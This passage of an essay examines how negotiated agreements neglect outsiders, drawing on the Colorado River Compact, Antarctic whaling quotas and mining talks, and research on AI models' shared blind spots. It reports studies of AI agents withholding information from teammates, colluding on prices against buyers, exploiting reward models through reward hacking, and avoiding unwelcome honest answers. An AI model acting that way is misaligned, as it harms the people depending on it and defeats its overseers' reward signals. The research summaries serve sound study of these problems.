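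Language models can also fail to help when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies. The copies lost nothing by sharing, and all were instructed to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when every request was answered automatically, but only 15% when the requests were automated and it just had to answer them, so its low score came mainly from withholding information.

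A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had this problem, much as negotiators in Experiment 4 did more for the neighbours after thinking about what the neighbours could do for them. However, the agents here were failing teammates they had orders to help, which is a different fault from ignoring a stranger. The eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested date from 2025 and differed enormously, so the results are a poor guide to how any particular newer model would behave.

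Price-fixing experiments do include people outside the conversation, the buyers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played both buyers and sellers in a simulated market. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure to make more profit increased it. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for ways of sustaining cooperation between models, warns of the same danger, that agents may cooperate while disregarding everyone else's utility.

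Collusion became harder to sustain with more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a price effect of 36% with three patient language-model agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Mixing language models with a different type of learning algorithm prevented sustained collusion, because the other algorithm could not interpret their pricing signals. Buyers did better in these cases because the sellers failed to coordinate, not because any seller cared about them, just as the marsh kept its water while the dam talks were failing. Buyers could lose that protection if sellers learned to coordinate across different designs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, since few studies observe agents trading together in a live market, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

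### Interests missing from the payoff table

In all the negotiation experiments with human participants, the experimenters tell at least one decision-maker exactly what the outsider stands to gain or lose, so the results measure neglect of known interests. Parties with goodwill could also ignore a feature of the world because none of them has ever thought about it. Experimenters can't easily study this, because they have to think of a feature before they can put it in a payoff table.

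Experimenters could withhold information about a group of outsiders from the negotiators. For example, the students in Experiment 2 could have learned about the neighbours only if they asked. The share of pairs who asked would roughly measure how often negotiators look for outsiders. If each point taken from the neighbours earned the pair a point, the experiment could also show whether pairs stop early or push the neighbours to the minimum, and whether learning about the harm changes this.

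*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports a partial version of such a test, using software agents. Agents doing one another favours often harmed an absent team they had not been warned about, even though harmless ways to help existed. Feedback about the damage made this less common, but someone must first decide what counts as damage and how to detect it.

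## Treaties that left something out

People who negotiate real treaties rarely have a table of what their neighbours stand to gain, as the students in the negotiation experiments did, and their agreements can govern a river or an ocean for decades. Under two well-documented agreements, on the Colorado River and on Antarctic whaling, something the terms did not protect almost disappeared. In a third case, two governments refused a convention on mining in Antarctica and got a ban instead. Historians study these agreements because of how they turned out, so the cases can show how such losses happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

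### Dividing the Colorado

In January 1922, eight commissioners met in Washington to divide the water of the Colorado River. They represented seven western states and the federal government, according to the Utton Center, a law centre at the University of New Mexico. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, chaired the meeting.

Western water law gave priority to whoever used water first, so the upstream states feared that fast-growing California would claim the river before they could develop their own farms and cities. California wanted a large dam for water and flood protection. The dam needed money from Congress, and the upstream states could hold it up. Kuhn and Fleck (2022), in their history of the talks, note that more than 20,000 settlers were already farming the Imperial Valley, which is part of the river's delta. The settlers saw the floods that had built the delta as a danger.

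The commissioners signed the Colorado River Compact that November. Article III, as reproduced in the *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020), gives the Upper Basin and the Lower Basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year each, in perpetuity. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot (about 1,233 cubic metres). The article also lets the Lower Basin increase its use by another million acre-feet. If the United States ever recognized a Mexican right to the river's water, that water would come first from any surplus.

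The commissioners reserved no water for the rest of the delta, which lies mostly in Mexico, where the river meets the Gulf of California. Another clause of Article III bars the lower states from demanding water that they cannot reasonably use for homes or farms. Some people valued the delta as it was, but they had no vote in the negotiations. The Cucapá had long fished and farmed there, and in 1922 the forester Aldo Leopold, later a famous conservationist, canoed through its green lagoons with his brother.

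The basin's tribes were in a different position because they had a legal claim to water. The Supreme Court had recognized such claims 14 years earlier, in *Winters v. United States*. According to the Utton Center's *Episode 15*, Hoover raised the matter late in the twentieth meeting and called his proposed clause the "wild Indian Article". It became Article VII, which says only that the Compact does not affect the federal government's obligations to tribes. The magazine *High Country News* notes that the commission consulted none of the basin's Indigenous peoples, who include 30 federally recognized tribes today.

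The commissioners therefore knew of the tribes' interest and set it aside. But the tribes' legal claim survived, and in 1963 the Supreme Court awarded five tribes on the lower river the right to divert about 900,000 acre-feet a year. That water counts against the shares of the states where the tribes live. Nobody had a comparable claim to water for the delta.

### The river stops short of the sea

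In the imaginary valley, a good mediator gets the dam built sooner. Hoover's mediation had the same effect. Congress approved the Compact and the dam, now named after Hoover, in a single act in 1928.

Mexico joined the bargaining over the Colorado River in 1944, when it negotiated a treaty that guarantees it 1.5 million acre-feet a year. This did not help the delta, because Mexico had the same concern as the other parties. It wanted the water mainly for farms in the Mexicali Valley, and the treaty ranks fishing and hunting sixth of seven uses. From 1950, the Morelos Dam, just below the border, let Mexico divert nearly all the water that arrived.

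Glen Canyon Dam closed its gates in 1963, and almost nothing reached the gulf while its reservoir, Lake Powell, filled. The river has run dry before the sea in most years since then. The main exceptions were floods in the 1980s and 1990s that the reservoirs could not hold. The flow at the mouth has therefore been at zero, the lower bound that the theorem predicts, for long periods.

Some of the wetlands remain. Since 1977, a drain has carried salty run-off from Arizona farms into an old part of the delta, where it feeds a wetland of about 40,000 acres called the Ciénega de Santa Clara. Nobody wanted the water because it was too salty. The United States has since built a desalting plant at Yuma that could make it usable, but the plant has run only briefly since its completion in 1992. The wetland survives partly because running the plant costs more than the water is worth.

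Competition might have drained the delta even without a Compact, since each state could have claimed water by using it. But the states did reach an agreement, and it was not a failed bargain, because no party to it was trying to get water to the sea. Part of the loss came from the commissioners' mistaken belief that the river carried more water than they were dividing. Its natural flow at Lee Ferry, the boundary between the basins, has averaged only about 12 million acre-feet a year since 2000. If the surplus had existed, some of it might have reached the delta, though nothing in the Compact would have stopped a later dam from capturing it.

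### How the delta gained defenders

By the 1990s, scientists and conservation groups in both countries were asking for water for the delta. In 2003 a US federal court rejected a lawsuit by some of these groups, holding that the government had no discretion to send Mexico extra water for endangered species. The groups had more success with the International Boundary and Water Commission, which administers the 1944 treaty through decisions called *minutes*.

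Minute 319, which the United States and Mexico signed in November 2012, settled several issues together. An earthquake in 2010 had damaged Mexican canals, and Mexico wanted to store water in Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. The United States wanted Mexico to share the cuts in a drought. As part of the deal, the governments agreed that the Colorado River delta would receive about 158,000 acre-feet of water over five years. Conservation groups had to supply a third of it, and they obtained water rights for this from Mexicali farmers.

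The rest went into a single artificial flood, called the *pulse flow*. Operators opened the gates of the Morelos Dam on 23 March 2014 and released about 105,000 acre-feet over eight weeks. People in San Luis Río Colorado gathered in the usually dry riverbed to celebrate. Most of the water sank into the sand, but in May the river briefly reached the sea. Plants along the channel grew greener that year and then gradually faded.

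Under Minute 323, from September 2017, the United States, Mexico and the conservation groups each agreed to supply a third of another 210,000 acre-feet by the end of 2026. That is about 23,000 acre-feet a year, or 1.6% of Mexico's allotment. This resembles the model's result when concern is faint, and it is far too little water to restore the old delta. Restoration teams have therefore focused on watering selected sites.

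The conservation groups could not have blocked the rest of either deal. They gained influence because they brought water and money, and because Mexico and the United States already had other things to trade.

A dispute among much larger users now makes the delta's supply less secure. The rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead expire at the end of 2026. After years of talks, the seven states could not agree on new ones, so the federal government published its own final plan in July 2026. Cohen and Fernandez (2026), in *Utah is ‘encouraged’ while Arizona sees the feds’ Colorado River plan as ‘draconian’*, report that Upper and Lower Basin states reacted differently. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, warns that the plan might lead to a legal fight.

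In August the Interior Department (2026) issued guidelines for 2027 and 2028 and a ten-year framework for developing later ones. The two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill. The department says it drew on proposals from both basins and from the tribes, which is a change from 1922. Minute 323 also expires at the end of 2026, so any water for the delta after that depends on a further agreement between the two countries.

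### One quota for four kinds of whale

The Compact never mentions the delta. The agreements on Antarctic whaling were about whales, but they failed to protect any particular species because of the unit in which they set the quota.

Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, traces the unit to a collapse in the price of whale oil. In the 1930/31 season, whalers in the Antarctic killed more than 40,000 whales, and the price fell by about half. The Norwegian and British companies agreed to produce less. The British wanted limits in numbers of whales instead of barrels, so that crews would extract all the oil from each carcass. But a large whale yields much more oil than a small one, so the companies needed a rate of exchange. They created the *blue whale unit*:

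1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpback whales = 6 sei whales

Governments kept the unit after the Second World War, when they set up the International Whaling Commission. Each year the Commission set one limit for all the factory ships in the Antarctic. If *b*, *f*, *h* and *s* are the numbers of blue, fin, humpback and sei whales killed, the rule for a limit of 16,000 units was

*b* + *f*/2 + *h*/2.5 + *s*/6 ≤ 16,000

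Whalers could reach this limit by killing 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales or any equivalent mixture. The Commission sometimes shortened the season or closed areas for a species, but the limit itself did not depend on how many of each species were still alive.

Scarcity did not protect the blue whale much either. A fleet that hunted only blue whales would have stopped sailing once they were too rare to cover the cost of the voyage. Under a combined quota, fleets could cover that cost by catching fin whales, and a crew that happened to meet one of the last blue whales still had good reason to kill it.

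| Season | Limit in units | Reported catch in units |
|---|---|---|
| 1932/33 | 18,584 | 16,985 |
| 1951/52 | 16,000 | 16,006 |
| 1958/59 | 15,000 | 15,301 |
| 1962/63 | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1966/67 | 3,500 | 3,511 |
| 1970/71 | 2,700 | 2,470 |

These totals don't show how the mix of species changed. Blue whales made up 80–90% of the units in the early 1930s and about half by the end of that decade. From 1955/56 to 1962/63 they made up only 8–11%, and then almost none. The total stayed near the limit through the 1950s because the fleets turned to fin whales. They later turned to sei whales as well.

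The Commission fully protected blue whales throughout the Southern Hemisphere from the 1965/66 season, when few remained. *Circumpolar Diversity and Geographic Differentiation of mtDNA in the Critically Endangered Antarctic Blue Whale* estimates that there were 235,000 to 307,000 Antarctic blue whales before whaling and fewer than 400 in 1972, less than 0.2% of the original population. There were about 2,280 by 1998, and *Historical baleen plates indicate that once abundant Antarctic blue and fin whales demonstrated distinct migratory and foraging strategies* puts the number today at about 3,000. The same paper estimates that the fin whale population, once 400,000 to 600,000, fell to between 15,000 and 40,000.

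Some of the destruction came before the unit existed. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* estimates that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell from 24,700 in 1904 to about 700 in 1926. During that period, Britain licensed whaling stations around South Georgia without limiting their total catch.

### Seats without a veto

Some people at the Commission wanted to save the whales, including a few who could vote. Scientists repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species, and each time the Commission answered that this was impractical. In 1960 it promised to bring the quota into line with the scientific evidence by July 1964, and it appointed three outside experts, including Holt, to provide that evidence.

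The experts reported in 1963 that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction. They estimated that fin whales could sustain a catch of about 2,500 units a year but could not give a figure for sei whales. The Commission set the limit at 10,000 units. Any government could exempt itself from a decision by filing an objection. Many members who preferred 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected the whaling countries to object to a lower number, which would have returned the limit to 15,000.

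The next year, no proposal got the required three-quarters of the votes, so there was no binding limit, and the whaling countries announced a voluntary one of 8,000. The United Nations' food agency, which had been helping with the science, warned that it would not assist in "more efficient destruction of the resource". The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in 1965 because the Commission kept ignoring the committee's advice.

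A veto can protect the marsh in the valley, but in the whaling talks it protected the whalers, because whaling was already under way and would continue if the talks failed.

Competition made the problem worse. The United States insisted that the 1946 whaling convention bar the Commission from dividing the quota among countries, so each fleet raced to take as much as it could before the season closed. This encouraged countries to build more and bigger ships, which needed high quotas to pay for themselves. The five countries whaling in the Antarctic did not sign an agreement to share the catch until 1962, and by the following season they could not find enough whales to fill the quota.

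The Soviet fleet also cheated on a large scale. In 1993, Russian scientists revealed that it had falsified its records for decades. In the 1958/59 season it reported 1,600 units but took 4,169, a difference of about 17% of the whole official catch that season. Soviet crews also killed nearly 3,000 right whales, which were supposed to be fully protected, and many humpbacks after they too gained protection. Cheating explains a good deal of the decline in these species, but less of the decline in fin whales, because the legal quota was already far too high.

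Holt argues that honest cooperation among the companies would not have saved the whales. He relies on the mathematician Colin Clark, who showed that exhausting a resource can be more profitable than conserving it if the resource grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere. Suppose a stock of whales is worth £100 million and can supply £4 million of oil a year indefinitely. An owner who sold the whole stock and invested the money at 8% would earn £8 million a year. A company with no rivals would therefore have a reason to use up the whales if it cared only about profit. Salvesen, the largest British whaling company, moved its whaling profits into road haulage.

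This seems to explain the general decline better than its speed. Clark's later work found that the most profitable course is gradual and avoids heavy spending on ships, but the Soviet Union added three new factory ships between 1959 and 1961, just before catches collapsed. The whaling countries did value whales, but mainly for their oil and meat, much as the town in the valley might value the marsh for filtering its water.

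The International Whaling Commission dropped the blue whale unit from the 1972/73 season and set limits by species. By then the fleets had begun to hunt the much smaller minke whale, which earlier whalers had thought not worth hunting. Countries that did not hunt whales kept joining the Commission, and in 1982 it voted for a pause in all commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. These new members widened the Commission's coverage, but only after most of the large whales were gone.

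### Refusing a mining treaty

During the 1980s, the countries that govern Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty negotiated rules for mining there before anyone had tried it. The possible gains were uncertain. *Mining the Antarctic* (2016) lists signs of iron ore, copper, gold, platinum, oil and coal, but says the exact extent of the deposits is still unknown.

The Antarctic Treaty countries adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington in June 1988. In the preamble, they praised the treaty system for protecting the environment, and the rules required adequate information before any decision about mining. Opening an area to mining would have needed a consensus. Environmental groups still opposed the convention because they wanted no mining at all and expected that a procedure for approving mines would eventually lead to some being approved.

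The groups had no vote, but they persuaded governments that did. In January 1989 an Argentine ship ran aground and spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and in March the *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. That May, Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign. France soon joined Australia in calling for a ban, after a public campaign by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau.

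Both countries claim territory in Antarctica. The convention could not take effect without the claimant countries needed for its institutions, so the two countries' refusal amounted to a veto. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, 19 countries signed and none ratified.

Australia's motives were mixed. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, objected partly because the convention might weaken Australia's territorial claim and gave the country no special right to royalties.

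In October 1991 the Antarctic Treaty countries signed the Madrid Protocol, which took effect in 1998. Article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, with no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The United States insisted on a way to leave the ban in future. Under the resulting compromise, any country with voting rights under the treaty can request a review from 2048 onward, but the countries cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force.

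Refusal worked in Antarctica because the countries had agreed not to mine while they negotiated, so the continent stayed as it was when the convention failed. In 1964, by contrast, whaling ships sailed even though the whaling talks had failed.

It is hard to say how much mining the refusal prevented. No company had a profitable project waiting, and the convention's consensus rule might have kept mines out for decades anyway. Governments also gave up little by accepting the ban, because nobody had found a way to exploit the deposits. Water for the Colorado delta is harder to secure, because nearly every acre-foot now has to come from somebody already using it.

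## What AI systems overlook in common

Mexico's entry into the bargaining over the Colorado River did not help the delta, because Mexico, like the American states, wanted the water for farms. AI systems that bargain with each other could also overlook the same things, even if they come from rival companies on different continents, because they learned from much of the same writing. In the common-cause calculation, five parties with a rare shared cause for overlooking something were equivalent to fewer than two independent parties.

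Researchers have compared models' mistakes, answers and preferences, but nobody appears to have directly measured what a group of models would all sacrifice. The evidence therefore has to come from studies of related questions.

### Reward models with the same flaws

The closest experiment involves *reward models*, learned scorers of AI answers. To build one, developers typically show people pairs of answers and train a model to predict which they will prefer. They then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has a flaw, the language model tends to exploit it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An obvious defence is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score each answer together. An answer that one of them wrongly scores highly may get low scores from the others.

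In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this defence. They trained five language models from scratch on samples of the same web text, changing only the random seed, which determined each model's starting values and the text it saw. From each model they made five reward models, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Each ensemble combined five reward models, either all from one original model or from all five.

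All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test answers, but they disagreed about answers that one of them had selected as especially good. Reward models built on the same pretrained model as the selecting one also tended to overrate those answers, while those built on other pretrained models scored them considerably lower. Pretraining on web text had left related reward models with errors in common.

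Mixed ensembles did better as a result. When they picked the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated their pick above the starting model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built on one original model and 85.3% for single reward models. But certain tricks still earned undeserved high scores from every member of the mixed ensembles.

| What the reward models were for | What the language model learned to do |
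|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Write about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data |
| Good summaries | Double the length of its summaries and copy much more from the source |
| Factually consistent summaries | Write shorter summaries with fewer numbers |

The summaries in the last row lost detail much as the marsh lost water. Those reward models checked only whether a summary was consistent with its source. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source, so leaving out detail could raise the score, and five scorers that didn't measure detail protected it no better than one. The lists are a different kind of failure, because there the reward models all mistakenly rewarded something.

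Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using only the lowest of the five scores, which gives each reward model something like a veto. This generally worked less well than averaging. A veto can't stop a flaw that none of the reward models penalizes, and training pushes the language model towards those flaws. As its answers move further from the examples the reward models were trained on, all five may score them wrongly in the same direction.

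These were small models by today's standards, and the members of each ensemble differed only by chance. Models from rival companies should differ more. But more recent theory suggests that the basic limit doesn't depend on size. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analysed the standard form of this training, in which the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

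*e*^(*r*/λ)

Here *r* is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If a reward model scores an answer δ points too high, the odds of producing that answer rather than a correctly scored one rise by a factor of *e*^(δ/λ).

If λ is 0.2 and one reward model overrates an answer by one point, that error raises the answer's odds 148-fold when the model is used alone. In an ensemble of five where the other four models score the answer correctly, the average error is 0.2 points and the odds rise only 2.7-fold. If all five make the same mistake, the average error is still one point and the odds again rise 148-fold. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward when its members' errors are unbiased, but adding members does not remove an error they all share.

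### Models that are wrong together

Comparisons across developers mostly use exam questions, which have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

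Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 7 points in the first set and 2 in the second, so choosing models from different companies removes little of that agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they had different developers and designs. This suggests that future systems may not correct one another's mistakes, though more accurate models also make fewer of them.

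A blind spot depends on how often models miss the same thing, as well as on whether they miss it in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If the two have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

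Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, partly by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

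The formula shows why mixing families achieved so little. If two parties each miss a fifth of 200 dimensions, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the expected number of shared misses from 19.5 to 16.3. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each party's miss rate reduces it to 8.5. With two parties, making each one more attentive can therefore help more than pairing less similar ones.

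*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it compared missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If the models had made independent errors, they would have shared only about three misses, even with an average miss rate of 80%. Some of the 160 questions may have been very hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of software showed that uneven difficulty itself produces shared misses.

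In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked them at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share that five or six firms ranking at random would leave out. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some firms would have drawn the same model, so the 20% doesn't only reflect different models overlooking the same suitable people. Still, an applicant whom one model overlooked was much less likely to be noticed by the others than the number of firms would suggest.

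Factual errors can harm the marsh. If every delegate wrongly believes that the herons can manage on 5 units of water, a well-meaning deal may leave them only 5. A biologist could correct that belief, but delegates who don't care about herons can still drain the marsh even when they have all the facts right.

### Similar answers and a human yardstick

Open-ended requests have no correct answer, so they show which ideas models tend to produce first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For example, many models compared time to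 a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format even if their ideas are quite different. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request with different ideas. The original pairs still showed some convergence, exceeding 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated requests as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

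This correction matters for coverage because a high average similarity can hide many rare ideas, and a bargain can protect something that only one party cares about. In the original data, 90% of the answers about time mentioned a river, but the answers also contained 143 other comparisons, such as a thief. These rare ideas help only if some party actually holds them. One model's brainstormed lists supplied nearly half of the different comparisons, and mentioning an idea once in 50 answers is little evidence that a model would defend it.

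People often compare time to a river too, so the similarity between models has to be measured against the similarity between people. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and readers each picked out about a fifth of the sentences in a text, or 14 sentences in the main example. Two readers had about 4.1 choices in common, and one pair of leading models had 8.7. Much of this overlap reflects the length and position of the sentences. The readers shared 0.6 more choices than those features predict, and the leading pair shared 2.8 more.

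That pair is an extreme case. The median pair among the 153 tested shared about 1.3 extra choices, still more than twice the human figure, and 28 pairs fell below the human estimate. Pairs of models that differed in company, country, size and release policy shared about 1.5. These results show that models leave out much of the same material, although choosing which sentences to keep is quite different from choosing which marsh to keep.

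The largest comparison of AI systems with people concerns broad values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday chatbot requests, some of which the researchers had selected to express contrasting values, such as secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus economic or physical security. The researchers then had 21 models write their own responses to the same requests.

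People in every country varied widely. In English, all 21 models gave answers that were almost entirely secular and favoured self-expression, but only 41% of the human scores fit that pattern. Each participant's score came from about 14 relevant requests, compared with 42 for a model, so chance probably exaggerates the variation among people, but it can't easily explain why all the models gave such similar answers. The pattern was weaker in other languages, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

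### Whether preferences converge

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The more capable the models were, the more similar their estimated values were.

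A later comparison, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), found even closer agreement. Ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, faced 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and chose among actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence. Their overall value profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. Among 47 people, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

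That contrast is partly an artefact of measurement. Each person made about 107 choices, while most of the models answered 15,000 questions, so the models' profiles contain far less chance variation. The survey also reduced all values to ten broad categories, so two models could put the same weight on benevolence but disagree about whether it extends to animals such as herons.

Models differ more when they have to act on their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and had each model start work on the task it chose. The median correlation between two models was about 0.79 when they chose among types of questions, but only 0.5 to 0.6 when they chose among occupational tasks, where a few pairs showed no agreement. Given free time and some software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended towards mathematical pictures,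 while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise found that models from different companies chose materially different portfolios from the same menu of investments. Such differences could make bargaining harder, but they don't necessarily widen the range of things that at least one party values, since a cautious investor and a bold one may both care only about money.

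Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would probably not welcome. This tendency is more worrying for people outside a deal, because a model that behaves the same way when negotiating for the farmers may not volunteer that their dam will ruin the fishing families. The experiment gave the models a choice between questions and did not test whether they withhold information in negotiations, so the finding is only a reason to check.

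Any list of a model's preferences also depends on the job the model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models choices like those used by Mazeika and colleagues while the models wrote news articles, Reddit posts, school essays or video scripts. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed much the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. If a marsh is worth a tenth of a tap in one setting, a change of that size could make it worth about a quarter or a twenty-fifth of a tap in another. Two copies of one model might therefore bargain somewhat differently on different jobs, and two different models might look more alike in a test than at work.

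The causes of this similarity are still uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data, and Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text written by other models. Developers also tend to train for the same goals, such as helpfulness, and may leave out the same things. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), animal welfare gets little attention in initial training and even less in later stages.

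### Tests involving animals, future people and digital minds

Similarity between models can't by itself show that they overlook something, because models that all gave weight to herons would also give similar answers. Finding an omission requires testing how models treat a particular group or feature.

Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, ran such a test for animals. They had ten models from five developers act as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The seven options included a bullfight and a visit to a farm that breeds fighting bulls, along with a flamenco show and a cathedral tour. The researchers used 13 such scenarios and varied the prices, ratings and order of the options to produce 156 results per model.

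An agent that chose at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models scored significantly lower, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

A model can score below chance without liking cruelty. The researchers wrote each request so that a harmful option matched it best, and a model that cared only about satisfying the customer would often book that option, causing harm as a by-product, as in the valley.

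The models also tended to fail on the same scenarios. Across all ten, the agents avoided an Orlando marine park in only 1% of runs and a Moroccan camel ride in 2%, but they avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii in 83%. They did better on activities whose welfare problems get more publicity, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Thirteen scenarios are too few to establish why. But if publicity is the reason, a bargain among many such models would mainly protect animals that human campaigners have already made famous, and adding another model would do little for the others.

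Brazilek and colleagues then told the models that they worked for a company that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places. The models avoided the harmful options more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points (48 on average), and Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 94% of the time. The models could evidently recognize many of the harms. The improvement may reflect a weak concern that the instruction brought out, or simply obedience to the employer. In a bargain, the difference would matter mostly when the employer had no interest in animals, and the models had already done badly under that condition.

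There is less evidence about digital minds, and it shows less sign of indifference. In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. The choices were hypothetical, the model is now old, and trade-offs of this kind are unstable. If other models make similar choices, at least some digital minds would have defenders when AI systems bargain. A model that values itself might still ignore simpler digital servants, just as people who value human welfare often neglect animals.

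No one seems to have published a comparable test for people not yet born. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts paid up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. But patience about money is a poor guide to concern for future generations, because a very patient investor may have no such concern.

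### Values that models state and values they defend

Companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including Anthropic's January 2026 constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Comparing these documents can identify groups that none of them mentions, which would be good candidates for testing, although a model may have learned to care about them anyway. Models could also give little protection to a group that every document mentions, because training may not instill a written value, or the value may not affect what the model does.

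Asking AI models what they overlook doesn't settle the question. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave models from 17 developers a questionnaire about their own habits, such as refusing too often. Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between the values models claimed and the values their choices expressed. People's claimed values also matched their choices only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.4.

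Even when a model's choices are consistent, they may have little effect on how it acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model works harder when success is tied to an outcome it prefers. According to Wang and colleagues, it found no reliable effect. A negotiator that prefers a living marsh on a questionnaire may not give up any water to get one. The best evidence would come from bargains in which models could gain by sacrificing something and researchers recorded what each model was willing to give up.

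Learning from human writing also gives some reason for hope, because a model trained on the work of farmers, fishing families, monks and ornithologists can describe concerns that no single group would think of. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models show only part of this breadth by default. Among sets of four ordinary answers from a model, only 15% included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized security. When the researchers instead asked for four responses "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Sets produced this way by one model also worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models for training models to learn varied preferences.

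A model could therefore be very useful before the bargaining starts, by drawing up a list of concerns like the one that jogged the business students' memories. The farmers and the town might learn from such a list that the marsh filters their water or that families downstream depend on its fish.

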